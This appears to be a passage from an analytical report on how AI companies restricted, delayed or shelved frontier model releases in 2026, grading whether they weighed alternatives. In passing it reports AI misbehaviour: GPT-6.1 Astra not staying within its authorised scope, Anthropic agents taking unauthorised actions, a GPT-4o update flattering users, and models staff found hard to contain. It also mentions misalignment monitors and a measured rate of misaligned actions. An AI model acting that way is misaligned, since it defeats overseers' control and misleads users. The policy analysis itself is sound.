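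A smaller model isn't necessarily better behaved. Although GPT-6 Astra was far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, it stayed within scope more often in OpenAI's tests. Sol's smaller size would have limited the harm it could do when it exceeded its scope, but only separate tests could show whether it did so less often than GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI was also giving the existing model, GPT-6 Astra, more independence. On 29 September, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, it added an appendix about "dots" to GPT-6 Astra's system card. OpenAI describes dots as always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. The two decisions are compatible if GPT-6 Astra follows its instructions much more reliably than GPT-6.1 Astra, its intended successor. But an agent that runs continuously has far more opportunities to make a rare mistake than a model that answers one request at a time, so approval of the September launch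 could not simply carry over to dots.

By November OpenAI had updated the smaller line again. Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon* included GPT-6.2 Sol in a comparison of prices.

### Two weeks of restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon

Google had a group of vetted organisations in place before it announced its strongest model. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program on 2 September, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's tools for cyberdefence. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, restricts access to approved teams, and forbids partners from reselling or sharing their access.

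On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public. It gave Fairwind's cyber defenders and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails, and gave the US government early access through a voluntary process. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, which quotes him, describes the aim as preventing misuse by hackers.

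Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google intended to use the wait to keep adjusting the public version's guardrails with feedback from early testers and strengthening safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Red teams inside and outside the company had tested these safeguards. Google had also set up monitors that watched the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it.

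Google said that paid API customers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, would get access next, but it gave no date. Outsiders also cannot tell from its promise to adjust guardrails how well those guardrails must perform before the launch can go ahead.

Google could have based a clearer condition on one of its examples. Early testers used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and other advanced models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. If Google had promised to wait until software makers fixed the most serious flaws that testers reported, the length of the delay would have depended on whether defenders were ready.

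On 13 October, after a 13-day wait, Google began selling access to Gemini 4 Argon to developers and businesses worldwide. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that Google also included subscribers to its cheaper Pro plan, which costs $20 a month in the US. That made the second step wider than the one Google had outlined in September. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

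Google had used the interval to test its protections further, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. On the day of the wider launch, it published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for Argon's latest model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the main evidence a reviewer would want about the guardrails, including which dangerous requests they apply to, how well they withstand jailbreaks, and what independent testers did.

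Thirteen days is a reasonable period for that kind of testing but very short for repairing software. Most repairs would fit into two weeks only if the rough estimates of patching times in *The Oracle's Gambit* were several times too high.

Defenders kept an advantage after the wider launch because the version without cyber guardrails stayed within the Fairwind programme. Google also opened the programme to hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. This expansion may do more for security than the two-week wait, since its benefit can last as long as the public guardrails hold. It also gives Google more accounts to protect against theft and misuse.

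### Argon at work inside Google

Google's engineers were using Argon before the public could. Its agents made changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across the company's data centres, and they replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder with Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Other agents rewrote more than 800,000 lines for the core of Fuchsia, one of Google's operating systems. Google was still auditing and testing those rewrites when it announced the model, rather than using them unchecked.

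Google appears to have benefited substantially from Argon, based on later figures. Digital Trends reports that Argon helped Google increase the number of code changes its agents submitted by more than 35%, while the number engineers had to undo fell by nearly a third. These are Google's own figures, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better products.

Google's safety report addresses the concern that a company can use a withheld model to build a stronger one. It finds that Argon and similar tools are automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but it finds no significant acceleration of the research as a whole. If that assessment is correct, two weeks of exclusive use gave Google's AI researchers only a small advantage. The advantage would be larger with a model that could do most of the research itself.

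The restriction also had a commercial cost. OpenAI had been selling Astra for nearly a month when Google announced Argon, and the two models had the same score on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Google was trying to catch up with its competitors and had just abandoned another planned model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, so waiting even two weeks was a sacrifice. But because Astra was already on sale, the wait kept less from attackers than it would have if Argon had been the first model of its kind.

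### Later Gemini 4 models

Google did not repeat the public wait when it announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, days after two other models, Carbon and Hydrogen. Neon sits between Carbon, which is for the hardest work, and Hydrogen, which is for quick everyday tasks. Google was already selling Carbon to programmers at an introductory price. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* announced that paying subscribers, businesses and programmers would start getting Neon that day, and that a version for cyberdefence would reach Fairwind partners "in the coming days".

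Vetted defenders had Argon 13 days before paying customers did, but customers could use the public version of Neon before defenders had the cyber version. This change makes sense if Argon's phased release was meant to test safeguards, because Google could use what it had learned in the next launch. It makes less sense if the purpose was to give defenders time to act before attackers had access to a better model.

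Google justified the launch by comparing Neon's safeguards with Carbon's. It described their protection against cyber and biological misuse as comparable and reported that Neon refused far fewer legitimate tasks. Neon refused 1.98% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a computer's command line, and none on a version of the test for scientific work. The announcement gives no corresponding figure for dangerous requests that the safeguards miss, so the comparison is reassuring only to readers who already have reason to trust Carbon's protections.

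Price also affects the risk. Google said it gave Neon strong safeguards because the model offered frontier-level abilities at higher speed and lower cost. On ExploitGym, Neon matched the best models while using half as many tokens as Carbon. An attacker who got past the safeguards could therefore make more attempts for the same money, even if Neon was no more skilled than Carbon at any single attempt.

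When Google's staff used Neon for programming, the company's misalignment monitor raised fewer alerts than it had with Carbon. Google put the same monitor on the public product. In a set of internal safety tests, Neon took a misaligned action 0.09% of the time. That rate is low for a single task but significant for agents that carry out millions of tasks, if the rate in real use is similar.

Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app seven weeks after Google announced Argon. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counted Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in that time. Argon had been restricted for 13 of those 49 days, or about a quarter. At that pace, even a short delay takes up much of a model's commercial life. A 24-week head start, the best length in one of the cases modelled in *The Oracle's Gambit*, would have lasted until long after Google replaced Argon.

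### Meta's delayed Muse model

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disclosed on 15 September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the AI industry did not need a general slowdown, which Amodei had called for three days earlier in his first essay on pacing AI development.

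Zuckerberg's example supports the claim that a company can hold back a launch without an industry-wide agreement. It does not show that companies will do so whenever the danger warrants it, because one delay is not evidence about the launches that went ahead. He also had a reason to present Meta's conduct favourably, since he was arguing against coordinated limits on it.

"Safety and security" could refer to several problems, each with a different remedy. If the safeguards were too easy to evade, Meta could have offered the model to vetted users while it improved the safeguards. If thieves could have stolen the weights, Meta would have needed to secure its own systems, because a narrower launch would not have solved the problem. If the model misbehaved, it might have needed further training. Meta might also have been applying its 2025 rule that high-risk models stay in-house.

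### The cases side by side

The table lists restrictions on a whole model separately from restrictions on its cyber abilities, because companies lifted the whole-model restrictions within days or weeks but kept the cyber restrictions.

| Case | Restriction | Stated reason | Duration | Published conditions for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved organisations | Request from the US government | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July | Wider release "in the coming weeks" |
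| GPT-6 Astra | Slower release, then Daybreak organisations first | Possible, later confirmed, Critical cyber ability | 27 days before launch, then a few days | Paying customers "in the coming days" |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features | Small group of trusted testers | Critical cyber ability | From 3 September, later opened to Red-tier organisations | Daybreak users to follow |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release shelved | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | From late September | Unclear |
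| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders, with early access for the US government | Need for a phased approach to prevent misuse | 13 days, 30 September to 13 October | Guardrails to improve with testers' feedback; no date |
| Argon without cyber guardrails | Fairwind partners and Google staff | Misuse by hackers | From 30 September, continuing after the wider launch | Vetting through Fairwind |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Cyber version for Fairwind partners only | Defensive use by trusted organisations | No wait for paying customers | Vetting through Fairwind |
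| Meta's Muse model | Launch delayed | Safety and security | Unclear; disclosed on 15 September | Unclear |

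## Whether the alternatives were seriously weighed

A restricted launch doesn't prove that a company compared it with anything else. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and a company could equally study five launch plans with care and then choose full release. Outsiders almost never see the discussion itself, so they have to look for signs of it. Five tests help:

1. The company names the options it rejected and explains why.
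2. Those options were still open before it fixed the launch date.
3. Its choice cost it something.
4. It wrote down its conditions for widening access before the first step, and kept to them.
5. An independent party could check the decision.

### What the tests can and cannot show

When a company names the options it rejected, critics have something to dispute. For example, if it writes that it preferred a public launch because too few small firms could pass its vetting, outsiders can challenge its estimate of how many would fail. But a company can write the list of rejected options after it has decided, or fill the list with options that nobody wanted. It can also explain why it rejected full release without explaining why it chose one restriction over another.

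A company finds it harder to choose a narrower launch once it has promised customers a date and paid for advertising. Outsiders rarely know when staff fixed the date, but they can sometimes see a company change the date or the terms after a bad test result. Such a change is good evidence that the company still had a choice. An unchanged date is weak evidence either way, because the tests may have gone well.

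A sacrifice is harder to fake than a statement of concern, but it doesn't show why the company made it. A company short of computing power might restrict a model because it can't run it for everyone. Judging companies by what they sacrifice can also undervalue a good decision. A company that compares its options carefully may find a much safer plan that requires giving up almost nothing, and it would then have no sacrifice to show as evidence.

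If a company sets a pass mark in advance, outsiders who know the mark and the results can tell whether the company kept to it, but not whether the mark was high enough.

The possibility of an independent check discourages false claims even if nobody carries one out. The checker needs access to the company's decision process as well as to the model. Testers who attack a classifier for a week learn how well it works, but not whether anyone at the company proposed a narrower launch.

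The five tests concern only whether a company considered the alternatives, so it could pass them all and still choose the worst plan, just as an American agency can after a proper environmental review.

### When there is no public record

A company that publishes nothing about rejected options may have considered several or none. Its silence is stronger evidence that it considered none if companies that do compare options usually publish the comparison.

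The lack of a published comparison doesn't show that a company failed to consider alternatives. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company compared its options and that it didn't. If one in five companies that make a comparison publish it, finding nothing published lowers the chance that this company made one from 50% to only 44%. If a law required publication and 95% of the companies that made a comparison obeyed, the chance would fall to about 5%. These figures are invented, but the current situation is much closer to the first case, because no AI law or framework requires companies to publish a comparison of launch plans.

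### Doubts and deadlines in 2025

Two episodes from 2025 give direct evidence that commercial signals or deadlines could outweigh caution. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published in early May, OpenAI said its automated tests had looked good and small trials with users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user tests and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

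The account is credible because it reflects badly on the company that wrote it. It also shows how comparing different kinds of evidence can mislead. User tests produced figures, while the testers had only an impression. People often approve of a model that flatters them, so the flattery may have partly caused the good figures. OpenAI later planned an opt-in trial before some launches, for users willing to give feedback. The company could have used this narrower form of release in April.

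The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. Staff and outside testers had days to assess new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

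Automation can save a lot of time in testing for known dangers, so a shorter test period is not necessarily worse. But a reviewer with less than a week has little chance to test several versions of a launch, and will probably test only the one the product team proposed. Neither episode shows how OpenAI made its decisions in 2026, when it had more dangerous models and stricter procedures.

### What staff told Axios

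*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and many employees no longer believed the public could have them safely. In internal tests, staff had found the models difficult or even impossible to contain.

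Employees with direct knowledge of the dangers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, giving a delay to pretraining as the example. Neither reply shows what executives would do with a finished model that customers want but staff distrust.

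With so many sources, the worry was probably shared by more than a few unhappy people, though those who speak to reporters may not be typical of their colleagues. The fear was also about the future, and the report does not describe any launch that executives forced through over staff objections.

The same sources described a debate about whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. The report is also evidence that people at both companies discussed an alternative to full release before any launch. Outsiders don't know how much this debate influenced the executives who make the final decision.

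### Models that stayed in-house

In 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Meta delayed a Muse model, and Anthropic postponed the general release of some of its newest models. Shelving a model weeks before it was due to go on sale is particularly good evidence that a company seriously weighed the alternatives, because by then it has usually spent most of what the model will cost to build.

METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research lists three other unreleased Anthropic models from the past six months, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

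A company may keep a model unreleased for reasons other than danger. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic described Model 2 as for internal use only and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because of the model's purpose. If so, Anthropic may never have planned to sell it, and may have given up nothing by keeping it in-house. Companies also drop models that perform badly or cost too much to run.

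Moving staff away from products is a clearer sacrifice. After its agents took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic therefore set conditions for ending this restriction, but it set no measurable conditions of this kind for its releases. These measures show that the company would make sacrifices for better security, but they don't involve choosing between ways of launching a model.

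### What it cost to hold back Mythos

Dario Amodei made the most specific claim about the commercial cost of a restriction. On 21 October he replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over its draft safety bill. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. One was withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger cyber safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

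The dates support only part of this. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks later. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks into that period, and it would have needed some of those six weeks to test any new model and prepare its launch. The extra delay was therefore probably closer to the remaining nine weeks than to the full 15.

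Anthropic had a lead to lose. When it announced Mythos Preview, the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. It scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The size of the lead in cybersecurity is less certain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who noted that OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, and Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* concludes from this that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have been several months ahead. These results could mean that a rival caught up while Anthropic waited, as Amodei claims, or that the cyber lead was small from the start. A small lead in cybersecurity wouldn't refute Amodei's claim,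 which was about the model as a whole.

R&D World also argues that a shortage of computing power, as well as the danger, probably influenced the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Three days before announcing the model, Anthropic had stopped its subscriptions from working with outside agent software, and a manager cited limited capacity. If Anthropic couldn't have run the model for everyone, it didn't lose those extra sales by restricting access.

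The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and a company can have both reasons at once. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organisations that defend important software rather than the highest bidders. But a possible shortage makes the cost of the restriction harder to estimate, and so does the fact that partners would pay for the model after using up their free credits.

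Amodei also told Calvin that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. Outsiders could check this more easily than a claim about a lost lead. They could compare how often each company's models refuse ordinary biology questions and ask customers why they switched. Amodei repeated the general claim in his November essay, writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

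### What the share prospectus says about delay

On 26 October, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In the risk section, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

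The filing also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Comparing launch plans would be one of the easier steps to skip under that kind of pressure.

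The disclosed delay concerns training, so it supports the claim that Anthropic will accept delays for security but doesn't confirm what it gave up by holding back Mythos.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. Five days earlier, Amodei had stressed those sacrifices to a safety campaigner. Both accounts may be accurate, but Anthropic had a reason to minimize the sacrifices to investors and emphasize them to its critics.

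A delay can also slow AI progress by much less than its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week pretraining delay if other research continued. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research attracted less attention, but he estimates that it would have a larger effect if the company kept to it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both estimates come from the model, and they measure time rather than lost revenue.

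### Delays that outsiders can't time

A critical blog, Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the training delay happened, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading.

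The blog's author accepts that there was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing does make the delay believable, but only the company's word supports its length and the reasons for it.

The point about products is weaker. Outsiders never saw the original dates for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 either, so they can't tell whether those launches were on schedule. A company that compared its options carefully would also keep releasing models it judged safe enough. Steady sales do limit how much a delay can have cost, though, and make it easier for a company to hold back one model.

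Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the rise is poor evidence that investors saw little cost in the delay.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, are meant to solve several problems, including dates that nobody outside can verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting them and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could follow the company's decisions about how to deploy its models. An evaluator with that access could find out whether staff had proposed a narrower launch, when, and who turned it down.

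On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

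Customer data, the design of the models and legally privileged information remain off limits. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for release decisions, because if lawyers helped write a comparison of launch plans, the company might treat it as privileged and METR might never see it.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and CNA notes that experts also worry about the companies choosing their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Accenture has a closer financial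 tie, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years.

By the end of November, no embedded evaluator was known to have published a finding on a particular release decision. METR's team had been in place for only about six weeks, so the lack of a published finding is weak evidence about what it may have found.

METR's report of 5 November came from a separate project that began earlier, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report covers how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not how the company releases them, but it is still the best available example of what deep access can produce.

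According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR could examine results from unreleased models and interview staff, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. A comparison of launch plans would include similar material, such as the abilities of unreleased models and the weaknesses of their safeguards, so a published review of that comparison might have similar gaps.

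The report still let outsiders compare Anthropic's progress with the threshold in its own policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR estimated a twofold speed-up, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything, but without METR's access, outsiders would have had far less reason to ask whether the company had crossed it.

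### The 2026 cases graded

In the table below, "Yes" means public evidence supports a pass, and "Partly" means the evidence is incomplete or disputed. "Unknown" means there is no public record. A "No" would require evidence that the company failed the test, and there is no such evidence in any of the cases.

| Case | Rejected options named, with reasons | Options open before the company fixed the date | Cost to the company | Conditions written first and kept | Decision open to an independent check |
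|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Yes, for full release and a public version with blocks | Unknown | Partly: some of a lead, amount disputed | Partly: better safeguards first, no pass mark | Unknown |
| Fable 5 | Partly: a launch without blocks, but not a longer wait | Unknown | Partly: lost customers, on Amodei's account | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Partly: OpenAI wanted wider access | Partly: terms changed at officials' request | Partly: 13 days of wider sales | Unknown | Partly: officials were involved |
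| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Partly: OpenAI slowed the model after early tests | Yes: paused internal work | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Partly: full release only, from press reports | Yes: OpenAI dropped a planned launch | Partly: a lost launch, perhaps softened by GPT-6.1 Sol | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Partly: immediate full release only | Unknown | Partly: 13 days while behind rivals | Partly: no pass mark, and a wider second step than announced | Unknown |
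| Meta's Muse model | Partly: "safety and security" | Partly: Meta moved the launch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's November holds | Partly: misuse safeguards not ready | Unknown | Partly: "costly delays", on Amodei's account | Partly: an undefined "higher standard" | Partly: evaluators in place, no findings published |

Mythos Preview has the best record of naming alternatives to full release. Anthropic also enlisted the world's largest technology and security firms, which could contradict its claims about the danger. Mowshowitz took the company's word partly for this reason, since a false alarm would have quickly backfired. The firms could confirm that the flaws were real, but they couldn't check whether Anthropic had considered including more partners.

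The release decision for GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of one that stayed open until late. The GPT-5.6 row shows little about how OpenAI weighs its options when left alone.

Some of these unknowns matter more than others. A company may have good security reasons to keep its list of rejected options private, and the list can still serve its purpose internally. A private condition for widening access may also guide staff, but it can't reassure outsiders, because they can't tell whether the company changed it after seeing the results. None of these companies published a pass mark before its first step, although doing so would have revealed much less than publishing the test results.

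The table also covers only models that a company restricted, delayed or shelved, which are the cases most likely to be publicly documented. Companies released other models in 2026 without restricting or delaying them. If they compare options only when a model alarms them, these eight cases will make their usual practice look more careful than it is.
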